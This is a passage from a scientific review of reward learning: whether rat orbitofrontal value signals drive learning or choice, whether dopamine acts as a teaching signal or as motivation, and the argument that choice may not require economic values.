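By this measure, 170 units (36%) followed outcome value around the time the rat entered the outcome port. At the peak for each signal, 61 units (13%) followed the value of the chosen port and 34 (7%) followed the difference between the choice values. Chance would produce about 1%. Slow drift in firing, which casts doubt on many reported action values in the striatum, is a less likely explanation here because the researchers compared each result with results from trial labels shifted along the session, which preserves slow changes in both firing and value.

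All three effects were small. Across the whole population, outcome value explained at most 0.82% of the variation left over by the other variables. Chosen value reached 0.29%, and the difference in choice values reached 0.21%, as Miller and colleagues told their referees. Some of the unexplained variation is unavoidable, because the number of spikes a neuron fires in a fifth of a second is very noisy. Outcome value explained about 3.5 times as much as the difference in choice values when measured by the mean across units, but only 1.6 times as much when measured by the median, so a minority of strongly tuned units accounts for much of the gap.

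One referee objected that the method understates the effect of variables that overlap with others, such as the difference in choice values. That difference is closely related to the combination of outcome port and reward, since water on the left and no water on the right both suggest that left is better. Miller and colleagues removed that combination from the analysis and found the same pattern. The referee also thought the contrast too weak to exclude a role in choice. In V4, a visual area of the cortex, pictures affect firing about five times as strongly as attention does, but that doesn't rule out a role for V4 in attention.

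This last objection is sound. The recordings show that the cortex encodes one kind of value more strongly than another, and the population signals differed in the same direction in each of the six rats. But a weak signal spread over many neurons could still guide a choice, and only interfering with the signal can show whether it does.

### Silencing at the outcome and at the choice

In nine other rats, the researchers used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides of the brain during one of three periods. The outcome period lasted from when the rat entered the outcome port until it had finished there. The choice period ran from then until the rat entered a choice port on the next trial, and the third period covered both. The researchers used each period on only about 7% of trials, so that poor learning could not build up over a session.

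Silencing during the outcome period lowered the planning index on the next trial (p = 0.0007), as did silencing during both periods (p = 0.007). Silencing during the choice period had no detectable effect (p = 0.64). In a direct comparison, the drop was larger for the outcome period than for the choice period (p = 0.007), which is better evidence that the periods differ than the non-significant result by itself. Four rats with optical fibres but no light-sensitive protein showed no effect in any period, so heat or distraction from the light is an unlikely cause.

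A rat may already decide at the outcome port where to go next, so timing alone does not prove that the silencing impaired learning. Miller and colleagues therefore looked at how the next choice depended on each of the last few outcomes.

### Which part of the calculation failed

They simulated three kinds of damage. To do this they split the learning rule so that the old value and the new reward had separate weights:

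$$V(o) \leftarrow \alpha_{\text{value}}\,V(o) + \alpha_{\text{reward}}\,r + (1 - \alpha_{\text{value}} - \alpha_{\text{reward}}) \times 0.5$$

The 0.5 is the average reward from random choices, and it fills in for any missing weight. In a healthy learner with a learning rate of 0.5, both weights are 0.5 and the last term is zero. On "silenced" trials, the simulation cut one of three quantities to 30% of its normal size: the weight on the old value, the weight on the reward, or the influence of the choice values on the next choice.

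The old value contains all the earlier outcomes, each counting half as much as the one after it. For a learning rate of 0.5, the influence of the last three outcomes on the next choice is therefore as follows, with the healthy learner setting the scale:

| What is cut to 30% | Latest outcome | One trial earlier | Two trials earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Influence of choice values | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
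| Weight on the new reward | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Weight on the old value | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.038 |

Damage that impairs the rat's use of learned values in choice weakens the effect of every past outcome on what it chooses, including the latest one. If the damage instead impairs the old value that learning updates, the latest outcome keeps its effect and earlier ones lose influence, because they are carried forward only through that value.

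The results in rats resembled the last row. After silencing at the outcome, the latest outcome had about its usual influence on choice (p = 0.2), but the two before it had less influence than usual (p = 0.004 and p = 0.02). The first is again a null result, in nine animals, but it is more informative than most null results. The latest outcome normally has the largest influence, so damage to choosing should have reduced that influence the most.

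More orbitofrontal units followed the delivery of water than followed outcome value, and they did so more strongly. Surprisingly, learning did not seem to rely on this water signal. If it had, silencing should have produced the pattern in the third row of the table, but it did not. The rats could evidently register the water without that signal. Ranking the signals by strength would therefore have misidentified the cortex's contribution.

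The pattern also suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies the running summary of past outcomes that the rat combines with the latest one. If another area stored that summary and the orbitofrontal signal were only the number subtracted from the reward, cutting the signal to 30% would preserve 0.85 of the old value (1 − 0.5 × 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.5) instead of 0.5. The previous outcome would then have a weight of 0.425 instead of 0.25. Earlier outcomes would therefore have more influence, but they had less in the silenced rats. An agent that uses values only as a baseline for adjusting its policy also fails to match the rats, because its preference for one option persists without the baseline.

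The published analysis covers the effect of silencing on the rat's next choice. Later choices could show whether silencing erased the stored value or only blocked its retrieval. If silencing made the rat overwrite that value with one that left out earlier outcomes, those outcomes should still have no influence two trials later. If the cortex only retrieves a value stored in another area, they should regain their influence.

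### What chosen value cells are for

The value neurons most often reported in choice tasks track the value of the option the animal chose. Miller and colleagues propose that these neurons provide an expectation used in learning. In the worked trial, a cell that supports choice should signal 0.62, the value of going left, while a cell that supports learning should signal 0.3, the value of the port where the rat ended up. Many more units tracked the value of the port than the value of the choice. On this reading, the chosen value cells in the juice experiments are outcome value cells, recorded in a task where the two values cannot differ.

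The researchers who discovered these cells in monkeys hold that the cells take part in the decision. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* treats chosen value as an output of a comparison made within the orbitofrontal cortex. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories of the area, reports that modelling work has shown the area's value neurons to be sufficient to generate value-based decisions. The modelling establishes that a brain could choose this way.

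Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, offer a newer version of the argument. They trained 20 artificial neural networks by trial and error on five choice tasks, including gambles, bundles of goods and sequential offers. The networks had no built-in value cells, but units with the familiar tuning emerged in all of them. After the offers appeared, the share of units that tracked offer value peaked first, then more units came to track chosen value, and finally the choice. When the researchers cut the connections among the units, the network still carried information about the values but could no longer choose.

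Units that track chosen value would be useful to these networks even if the choice never depended on them, although the sequence makes chosen value look like a step towards a decision. Each network had two outputs, one that selected an action and one that predicted future reward, and training improved both together. Once a network has settled on an option, a good prediction of future reward is the value of that option. Removing only the chosen-value units would support the decision account if it impaired the choice and not just the prediction.

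The rat experiment doesn't answer this question for monkeys either. In Setogawa and colleagues' monkeys, many orbitofrontal neurons tracked the difference in value between two options when the second option appeared, whereas few units in the rats tracked the difference in value between the choice ports. Applying electrical current to the monkey orbitofrontal cortex can also shift a choice on the same trial.

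### Reconciling the rats with the juice tasks

Miller and colleagues consider several explanations for the conflict. The orbitofrontal cortex might guide choices only between different kinds of goods, and their rats worked only for water. Gardner's results count against this, because silencing the area did not affect rats' choices between flavours when the choice was familiar. A difference between species could also explain the conflict. Constantinople, Brody and colleagues found no offer value signals in the area when rats chose between options that differed in amount and probability. Silencing it changed how past trials affected the rats' choices, but not how the offers did. However, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports both offer value signals and disrupted choices in mice, another rodent.

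In their most developed explanation, the orbitofrontal cortex helps to update a policy whenever the animal has something new to take into account. In the two-step task, that happens between one trial's outcome and the next trial's choice, so it looks like learning. In a juice task, it might happen between the offers and the monkey's response, and it would look like deliberation. Rats normally shift their preferences during a session if they have eaten their fill of one flavour just beforehand. Consistent with this explanation, Gardner's group found that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex impaired that shift.

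This proposal accounts for more of the evidence than the others, but it gives up some of the contrast between learning and choice in the study's title, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. If a monkey sees two offers, updates its policy in response and acts on the result a second later, defenders of the decision account would call the update a choice. The two accounts still differ over what the neurons contribute, because a comparison requires the values of both offers together, while an update of the kind seen in the rats requires the old value of one outcome at a time.

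### How far the result reaches

All three referees wanted a softer claim about choice, and one asked why the cortex should not support both learning and choice. Miller and colleagues replied that they had expected to find both roles. They revised the text to say that choice values were weakly but significantly present, and kept the title.

Another referee suspected that the task favoured the result. Learning about the outcome ports requires the planning system, but a rat could choose between the choice ports partly by habit, so silencing a planning area would disturb learning more than choice. However, a model that gave no direct credit to choices fit the behaviour well, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for habits based on reward. The rats did tend to repeat their choices regardless of expected reward, but replacing the choice values with a quantity that included this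 tendency did not change the neural results.

The values come from a fitted model, which later work has revised. In *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024) allowed the mixture of strategies to change within a session, which fitted the rats' choices better than a fixed mixture. Early in a session, rats tended to seek out the outcome port they had not visited recently. They then concentrated on collecting water, and later became less engaged. In four of the rats with recordings, outcome value coding was strongest in the middle phase, when planning from reward had the most influence on behaviour. It is not obvious why a signal that arose only from an error in the original model would follow this pattern.

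A more basic doubt is whether the rats planned at all. Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that an animal could produce the same choices by inferring which outcome port is currently the good one and switching between two stored habits, "go left" and "go right". Venditto and colleagues found no sign of strategies that switched whenever the good port did, but they say that their analysis does not rule this out. A rat like that would not calculate choice values, so one might think that the weak coding of them means little. But in the model

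$$Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right}) = 0.6 \times [V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right})]$$

so a neuron that tracked the rat's belief about which port is better would also have appeared to follow the difference in choice values. Few did. The result therefore counts against a strong orbitofrontal signal for choice whether the rats plan or switch habits. As Miller and colleagues note, it also sits awkwardly with the idea that the area keeps a constant record of hidden facts about the task, since the better port is the main hidden fact here.

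Heavy practice is a harder explanation to dismiss. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that the same group suggested heavy training as the reason their rats, unlike people, showed no sign of simpler reward learning. After thousands of trials with fixed transition odds, turning a belief about the outcome ports into a choice may need very little calculation. Another area may have taken over that calculation, or may do so only when the orbitofrontal cortex is silenced. The secondary motor cortex is one candidate. *Neural coding of choice and outcome are modulated by uncertainty* notes that earlier recordings there showed a value signal, as well as a choice signal that appeared sooner than in any other part of the rat frontal cortex. Silencing both areas during the choice period would test whether the secondary motor cortex compensates for the loss of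 the orbitofrontal cortex.

Studies in monkeys provide some support for a role in learning, but the results have depended on how the lesions were made. Early studies found that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex impaired monkeys' ability to credit a reward to the right choice, but those lesions also cut fibres passing through the area. When Peter Rudebeck and colleagues used a toxin that spares such fibres, the monkeys learned and chose normally. Damage to the neighbouring ventrolateral prefrontal cortex caused the learning problem instead. Miller and colleagues suggest that the rat's orbitofrontal cortex may perform the functions of both monkey areas.

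*Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* reports a clearer effect. Two monkeys had to update the values of items either from experience or by inference from the rules of the task. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex with a drug that acts on engineered receptors impaired both kinds of updating. Silencing only its connection to the caudate nucleus impaired updating from experience, while silencing only its connection to the mediodorsal thalamus impaired updating by inference. The drug's effect lasts for many trials, so the study lacks the precise timing of the rat experiment and relies on fitted models for evidence that silencing affected updating rather than choice. But the caudate receives dopamine, so it is a plausible site for a learning process that uses expectations from the cortex.

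## Does dopamine change the present choice or only later ones?

Dopamine's bursts and dips resemble prediction errors, so dopamine could drive learning in the striatum. But it could also change behaviour immediately, by making an animal more eager for the reward in front of it.

According to the teaching hypothesis, a burst of dopamine changes the strength of recently active connections, so the animal behaves differently the next time it is in the same situation. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued in 1998 that dopamine instead provides *incentive salience*, or "wanting". In their account, dopamine makes a reward or reward cue that is currently present more attractive, so the animal pursues it more readily and vigorously.

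Suppose a rat can press a lever for 2 drops of juice, and the effort of pressing cancels out 2 drops' worth of reward. Let the chance of pressing be

$$P(\text{press}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(kV - c)}}$$

where $V$ is the learned value of pressing, $c$ is the cost, and $k$ is the weight that the value has at the moment of choice. Normally $k$ is 1, so the rat presses half the time. If a burst of dopamine during the decision raises $k$ to 1.5, the chance of pressing rises immediately to 73% and returns to 50% once the dopamine has gone. If the burst instead acts as an extra prediction error of +2, with a learning rate of 0.1, the present choice stays at 50%. But $V$ rises to 2.2, so the rat presses 55% of the time on later trials, with no further dopamine.

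Experimenters can separate dopamine's effect on the present choice from its effect on later ones by controlling when dopamine changes and checking which choices change. A burst at the outcome comes too late to affect the choice that led to that outcome. A drug that acts for hours is less informative because it is active during many choices and outcomes.

### Stimulation that teaches

A procedure called blocking provides a strict test of whether dopamine acts as a teaching signal. A rat first learns that one cue, such as a tone, predicts sugar water. The experimenter then adds a second cue, such as a light, and gives the same sugar water. The rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the reward, leaving no prediction error. If dopamine carries this error, an artificial burst of dopamine when the sugar water arrives should make the rat learn about the light.

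Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues found in 2013 that stimulating dopamine neurons in rats could produce learning. Stimulation also made the rats slower to stop seeking sugar water after the researchers replaced it with plain water or withheld it. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (Long and Masmanidis, 2025) reviews this and related experiments. In a different task, Chang and colleagues (2016) briefly inhibited dopamine neurons when a reward arrived, and behaviour changed as it should after a negative prediction error.

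Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, found that an artificial burst imitating the natural response to a reward, which lasts only about 200 milliseconds, was enough to reinforce an action in mice.

In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, Stauffer, Lak and colleagues (2016) had monkeys choose between two pictures that were new to them in each session. Both pictures led to the same juice, but after one of them the researchers also stimulated dopamine neurons as the juice arrived. Two monkeys chose at random at first and came to prefer the picture paired with stimulation after about 10 trials. They showed no preference when the researchers put the optical fibre in the other side of the brain, where the neurons did not carry the light-sensitive protein, so heat from the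 light can't explain the result. A third monkey developed the same preference when there was no juice.

Stimulation came with the reward, after the monkey had chosen a picture, so it could only affect choices on later trials. In one monkey, six of the eight dopamine neurons tested also came to respond more to pictures that predicted stimulation. The preference for these pictures appeared even though many dopamine neurons lacked the protein that would let them respond to the light. On average across four animals, 37% of the dopamine neurons counted carried the protein. The share was about half near the injections and as low as 10% further away.

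These experiments show that dopamine can drive learning, but they don't show what the animal learns. A monkey that prefers one picture might have stored a higher value for it or only a stronger tendency to choose it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned how events were related. The rats associated the cues that came before stimulation with the events that followed, whether rewards or neutral cues, but the cues did not gain value of their own. If this holds generally, the temporal-difference rule is too narrow a description of the learning that dopamine drives, because in that rule the error changes only a value.

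### Dopamine during a decision

Dopamine neurons also respond when an animal sees its options, early enough in principle to affect the choice. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* describes recordings from 99 neurons in two monkeys that chose between a familiar picture and a new one. The familiar picture gave 0.4 or 0.1 ml of juice with equal probability, so its expected value was 0.25 ml. The new picture gave 0.4 ml with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75% and otherwise 0.1 ml, so its expected value was 0.175, 0.25 or 0.325 ml.

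When the monkeys chose the familiar picture, the neurons fired more if the new picture was worth less. Across all trials, the difference between the chosen and rejected options' values explained 91% of the variation in the averaged responses, more than either value did alone. It would be odd for the brain to use this signal to compare the options, because it can't subtract the rejected option's value from the chosen option's until it has chosen.

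The responses began to depend on the choice about 130 milliseconds before the monkey moved its eyes. Like Alikaya and colleagues, the researchers doubted that the signal helps make the current choice, since the brain may settle on an option well before the eyes move. The signal could still affect how quickly or firmly the monkey acts on its choice.

The timing also poses a problem for the idea that dopamine taught the monkeys their preferences. The monkeys favoured the better picture after about five trials, but the neurons' responses to the large drink did not reliably reflect its probability until about 36 trials. The researchers suggest that the preferences may have originated in other brain areas rather than mainly in dopamine prediction errors at the reward. The delay alone is not strong evidence against a teaching role, because a response averaged over noisy neurons can take longer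 to reach statistical significance than a preference.

### Willingness to work

Arif Hamid and colleagues proposed in 2016 that dopamine release tracks moment-to-moment changes in how worthwhile it is to work for reward. According to Long and Masmanidis, stimulating dopamine neurons made animals more likely to begin a rewarded task, and inhibiting the neurons made them less likely to. Incentive salience predicts this effect on whether an animal starts a trial.

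Dopamine could signal present motivation without a change in the firing of dopamine neurons. Ali Mohebi and colleagues proposed in 2019 that firing carries the prediction error, while cells within the striatum adjust how much dopamine the neurons' fibres release there. If so, recordings from the cell bodies would miss the motivational signal, and measurements of dopamine release in the striatum would mix it with the prediction error.

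Later measurements support only part of this separation between firing and release. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens rose with the recent rate of reward throughout the trial. Calcium activity in the cell bodies in the ventral tegmental area rose with it too. This activity usually reflects firing, yet the earlier work had found no such relation in the firing itself. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues suggest that calcium in the neurons' input branches may have contributed to the calcium signal from the cell bodies. Settling this would require recording firing, calcium and release in the same animals.

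Much of the evidence that dopamine affects motivation has long come from drug experiments. If researchers block dopamine after an animal has learned a task, the animal slows down. This seems hard to explain if dopamine is only a teaching signal, because a well-trained animal should have few prediction errors left to block.

Kato and Morita (2016), in *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation*, showed that teaching can explain the slowing if learned values fade. In a one-step version of their idea, an action brings 2 drops, the learning rate is 0.1, and the value loses 2% on each trial. Learning and forgetting balance when

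$$0.1 \times (2 - V) = 0.02 \times V$$

which gives $V \approx 1.67$. The prediction error therefore never disappears but stays at about 0.33. If a drug blocks the error, forgetting continues without any learning to offset it, and the value halves in about 35 trials.

Kato and Morita's full model repeatedly chooses to "go" or "stay" on the way to a goal. Without forgetting, blocking dopamine after training hardly changes the model's speed, but with forgetting the model soon slows down. The model also reproduces a well-known result in rats choosing between the arms of a T-shaped maze. Removing dopamine from the nucleus accumbens made the rats give up a large reward behind a barrier for a small, easily reached one, but they still preferred the large reward when there was no barrier. Kato and Morita represented the barrier as an extra step before the reward, which matters because values far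 from a reward fade most when dopamine is low.

The model shows that slower behaviour after a long-lasting drug is weak evidence that dopamine has an immediate effect, though dopamine may still have one. Even optogenetic stimulation can mix immediate effects with effects on learning. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* mentions a study of visual discrimination in which stimulating dopamine neurons appeared both to speed up mice's learning and to keep them working longer.

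### Patients who choose better on medication

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and the brain converts the standard drug, L-DOPA, into dopamine. Patients can take part both on and off the drug, so researchers can give it to them while they learn, while they use what they have learned, or both.

In 2012, Tamara Shiner and colleagues gave patients a task in which they first learned which symbols were most often correct and later chose among them. Patients chose better if they were on medication during the later choices, but being on medication during learning made no detectable difference. Peter Smittenaar and colleagues also found in 2012 that medication affected how patients used values they had already learned.

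These results count against the view that dopamine affects only learning, because a drug taken after learning cannot have improved that learning. But they do not show that a burst of dopamine makes an option more attractive. The medication raises dopamine for hours in many parts of the brain, and it might help patients remember the symbols, concentrate, or apply what they know to new pairs. Patients who have lost many dopamine neurons may also benefit from having their background level restored in ways that healthy people would not.

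### How strong is the immediate effect?

Stimulating dopamine neurons with light can release far more dopamine than a natural reward does, which may exaggerate dopamine's immediate effects. Coddington and Dudman (2018) therefore compared the neurons' response to stimulation with their response to a reward. Stimulating neurons in the substantia nigra made mice move only when the response was about five times the natural one. Stimulation that matched the natural response did not make the mice move, but it taught them to prefer the place where they received it.

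Long, Masmanidis and colleagues found a similar threshold in the striatum. Dopamine caused large, rapid changes in the firing of striatal neurons only when its release reached about three to four times the level for a natural reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons during a reward caused a small but statistically significant change. These results are the main support for what Long and Masmanidis call the learning primacy hypothesis, which holds that dopamine mainly supports learning and contributes less to rapid control of movement.

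They also review an experiment that compared the two roles in the same animals. After a cue, the animals licked in anticipation of a reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons just after the reward greatly reduced this licking. Inhibiting them before the reward, when the animals started to lick, had a modest effect for neurons in the substantia nigra and no significant effect for those in the ventral tegmental area. The pattern reversed when the researchers inhibited the secondary motor cortex, which helps start movements. The method could therefore detect an immediate effect on licking, so dopamine's smaller effect is probably real.

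Reward-matched stimulation may be too strict a standard, because drugs of abuse or very striking events might release more dopamine than an unexpected drink. Small changes in the striatum could also affect an undecided animal's choice.

*Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* reports such an effect on undecided monkeys. A monkey saw an object worth 0.12 to 0.42 ml of juice and could release a button to take it or keep holding to get a second, unknown object. On a random half of the trials, the researchers stimulated dopamine fibres in the ventral striatum while the first object was on the screen. They did this at 50 sites in two monkeys.

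Stimulation with light changed choices only for the object worth 0.30 ml, which the monkeys sometimes took and sometimes refused. Trials with and without light were mixed, so anything the monkeys learned from the light should have affected both. A difference between the two kinds of trial therefore reflects an effect on the present choice.

But stimulating some sites made the monkeys more likely to take the object, while stimulating others made them less likely to, and the average change was close to zero, which is not what incentive salience predicts. The effects varied more between sites than chance would produce, and each site's effect kept the same direction in the first and second halves of its trials. The monkeys did not release the button any faster. Dopamine can therefore influence a close decision, but this experiment does not show that it makes a reward more attractive. The researchers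 did not record how the light changed activity in the striatum, so the reason for the opposite effects is unknown.

### Rewards that work without dopamine

If animals learn which option to choose from dopamine errors, changing dopamine at the outcome should change the next choice. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues tested this in mice with a two-step task much like the one Miller and colleagues gave to rats. The mice chose a left or right port, which led to one of two reward ports (upper or lower) 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. The better reward port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%. The better port changed occasionally, and in some blocks both gave water half the time.

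Which reward port is better is a *hidden state*, a fact about the task that the mouse cannot see but can infer from where it finds water. Suppose the mouse thinks each port is equally likely to be the better one, so it expects water on half its visits to either. If it now finds water at the upper port, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{up is better}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

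If we ignore the blocks with equal odds, the upper port is now worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the lower one 0.32. The lower port has lost value although the mouse did not visit it. A learner that updates each port separately would leave the lower port's value at 0.5.

The dopamine signals followed the linked values. Reaching a port evoked less dopamine activity if the other port had given water on the previous trial than if it had not. In the nucleus accumbens, a higher port value raised dopamine when the mouse learned where it was going and lowered it at the outcome, as in a prediction error. This reversal was weaker or less clear at the other recording sites.

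The mice could have linked the two ports' values without inferring a hidden state. The model that Miller and colleagues fitted to their rats also lowers one port's value when the other delivers a reward, using an ordinary prediction error. In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' data, behaviour alone could not distinguish this strategy from inference. But if a dopamine prediction error produced the update, changing dopamine should change what the mouse learned from the outcome.

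The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of seven mice on a quarter of trials, either 0.2 seconds after the choice or at the outcome. Stimulation after the choice made the mice more likely to repeat it on the next trial (p = 0.008). Stimulation at the outcome did not (p = 0.17), although natural dopamine responses were largest then. Stimulation at the outcome also did not have the effect of a water reward, which would have made the mice favour whichever choice usually led to the port they had just visited (p = 0.72).

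A non-significant result can mean that an experiment was too small to detect an effect, so Blanco-Pozo and colleagues measured how strongly their data supported no effect. The data were about 21 times as likely if outcome stimulation had no effect as if it acted like a reward. In another seven mice, they inhibited the same neurons for one second and again found no effect on later choices. For inhibition at the outcome, the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of about 16.

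Stimulation and inhibition both worked in simpler tests. Mice poked a port repeatedly to get stimulation, and they were less likely to repeat an action that had just been followed by inhibition. Stimulation at the outcome also made mice start the next trial sooner (p = 0.0055). Dopamine released at the outcome could therefore affect how eagerly they worked without changing which side they chose.

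The outcome signal came at least 1.4 seconds after the choice, and this delay might explain some of the difference. Long and Masmanidis cite work on D1 neurons in which dopamine enlarged the contact points where the neurons receive input, but only if the dopamine arrived within about 2 seconds after the input. A burst at the outcome may therefore have come almost too late to reinforce the choice. But the mouse had poked the reward port only 0.2 seconds earlier, so the burst should still have raised the value of that port. A mouse that planned using port values should then have favoured the choice that usually led to that port, and these mice did not.

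Another objection is that the researchers targeted the ventral tegmental area, so dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra could have kept responding to water during the inhibition and driven learning in the dorsal striatum. This is a reasonable concern about the inhibition, but it explains less about the stimulation, since stimulating ventral tegmental dopamine neurons after a choice did reinforce that choice.

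### A fast network and a slow one

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a model with two neural networks to explain how reward could affect choice without dopamine at the outcome. The first network represents the prefrontal cortex. At each step, it receives the mouse's current observation and last action, and it learns to predict the next observation. Its units feed back onto one another, so activity from earlier trials can affect later predictions. To predict whether water will come, the network has to carry information about earlier outcomes, and this information amounts to a belief about which port is better.

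The second network represents the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. It receives the current observation and the first network's activity, and produces an estimate of future reward and a probability for each action. Prediction errors, which represent dopamine, slowly adjust its connections during training.

After training, the researchers fixed every connection in both networks, and the model still switched sides when the better port changed. When water arrives at the upper port, for example, the first network's activity shifts towards "up is better". The second network has already learned to go left in that state, so it goes left on the next trial. The reward affects the next choice because it carries information about which port is better, while the prediction error it causes has only a slow effect.

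The model also reproduces the effects of stimulation. An artificial prediction error just after a leftward choice strengthens the tendency to go left when both choice ports are lit, so the model is more likely to go left on the next trial. An artificial prediction error after a poke in the upper port strengthens the tendency to poke that port when it is lit, which has no effect on the choice between left and right.

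The first version of the model did not fully match the mice's behavior. Finding water affected the mice's next choice differently depending on the port, but finding none had much the same effect at either port. In the model, both effects depended on the port. To reproduce the mice's pattern, the researchers had to remove the observation from the first network's input whenever there was no reward. They did not show why a real cortex would lose that information.

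Other experiments support the idea that inference happens before the signal reaches dopamine neurons, but not only in the prefrontal cortex. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues, 2024), mice chose between two levers that gave a reward with probabilities of 70% and 10%, and these probabilities swapped without warning. Inference explained the mice's choices better than separate learning about each lever did. Damage to the ventral hippocampus on both sides of the brain made their choices look more like separate learning.

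When the hippocampus was damaged on only one side, the mice chose normally, but accumbens dopamine on that side no longer reflected what they could infer from the other lever. The hippocampus therefore seems to supply information that shapes dopamine errors. The normal choices are weaker evidence that mice don't need those errors, because the other hemisphere was intact. The model's first network carries the history of outcomes in its activity, so the model also fits Miller and colleagues' finding that silencing the rat orbitofrontal cortex at the time of the outcome weakened the influence of earlier outcomes.

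Stauffer and colleagues' monkeys may have responded to stimulation at the reward because they had more to learn than Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' mice. The monkeys saw new pictures in every session and had to learn which was better. The mice had trained for weeks on a task with a few recurring states, so they only had to work out which one applied. If so, stimulating dopamine neurons at the outcome should affect mice's choices early in training and lose its effect as they learn the task's structure. The experiments also differed in species, delays and the neurons the light reached, so researchers would have to test this within the same animals.

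### How one chemical could do both jobs

Dopamine could affect learning and motivation on different time scales. Brief bursts might change connections between neurons, while a slowly varying background level sets how readily the animal acts. The steady signal for reward rate in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' mice could play this motivational role, and the effects of Parkinson's medication fit a change in the background level. Long and Masmanidis also cite a 2024 study in which movement remained normal after researchers abolished rapid changes in dopamine.

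Experiments on isolated brain tissue complicate this division. A single brief pulse of light on dopamine fibres made D1 neurons easier to excite in less than a second, and the effect lasted at least 10 minutes. Such a long effect is poorly suited to helping an animal start one movement and then stop it. Long and Masmanidis suggest that it may be more relevant to the background dopamine level, since neurons in a living animal receive many pulses in 10 minutes and may be in this more excitable state all the time.

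Dopamine could also play its two roles in different regions. In mice, dopamine activity followed running more closely in the dorsal striatum and reward more closely in the ventral striatum. Inhibiting the substantia nigra before a reward affected licking slightly more than inhibiting the ventral tegmental area did. But the division can't be complete, because stimulating dopamine fibres in the monkey ventral striatum changed choices on the same trial, and dopamine release in the dorsal striatum of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' mice also reflected inferred values.

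Differences between dopamine receptors are a less promising way to separate teaching from motivation. Dopamine increases activity in D1 neurons, which promote approach, and reduces it in D2 neurons, which promote avoidance. Both effects should make an animal more willing to pursue a reward. Both types of neuron can also strengthen or weaken their connections in response to dopamine, so both can take part in learning. These differences also don't explain why stimulating dopamine fibres at some sites made the monkeys refuse the object, since stimulation should have made them more willing to pursue it, whichever type of neuron the dopamine reached. Explaining those refusals will probably require recording D1 and D2 neurons separately during stimulation, and researchers do not yet have well-established tools for controlling the two types separately in monkeys.

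## Can animals learn and choose without representing value?

When dopamine stimulation leads a monkey to prefer one picture, the monkey may have learned that the picture is worth more, or it may only have become more inclined to choose it. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that such an inclination is often enough to guide choice, and that people and animals make most choices without first working out what each option is worth.

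They define value narrowly, as the worth of a single item expressed as one number in a common currency. The number must also be cardinal, meaning that it belongs to the item and does not depend on what else is on offer. This definition excludes the values in temporal-difference learning, which are sums of expected future rewards. An animal could therefore learn to expect reward in a certain place without having an economic value for anything.

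The claim also became more cautious before publication. Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020) quotes the abstract of an earlier version, which considered the possibility that the brain does not represent value at all. The published version proposes only that the brain does not *by default* represent economic value and use it for choice. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can perhaps calculate values when it has to, such as when choosing between two closely matched goods. So finding neurons that encode value in one demanding task would not refute their claim.

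### Preferences without a scale

Many economists treat values only as a convenient description of choices. Milton Friedman compared economic decision-makers to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had mastered geometry. Hayden and Niv argue that neuroscientists have mistaken this description for something that must exist in the brain.

A person can even have stable preferences that no set of values could produce. Suppose someone looking for a flat takes the cheaper of two if the rents differ by more than $100, and otherwise takes the larger. Flat A costs $1,000 and has 50 square metres, B costs $1,080 and has 60, and C costs $1,160 and has 70. This person always takes B over A and C over B, because the rents in each pair differ by only $80, but takes A over C because A is $160 cheaper, so the preferences form an intransitive cycle.

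The flat-hunter's rule is a heuristic, a shortcut that ignores some of the information. Hayden and Niv's main example is the priority heuristic, in which people compare options on one feature, stop if that settles the choice, and otherwise move on to the next feature. This heuristic reproduces several well-known ways in which people's choices depart from standard economic theory.

Heuristics also offer a good explanation of the puzzle that led Daniel Bernoulli to propose subjective value in 1738. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Every possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli argued that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. But Hayden and Niv point out that a utility curve that flattens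 quickly enough to explain this reluctance doesn't fit people's other choices.

These successes show that choosing does not require values. They are weaker evidence that people seldom use values, because a large set of heuristics can fit more choices than a single utility function. People's choices are also mostly transitive, which a rule like the flat-hunter's does not guarantee.

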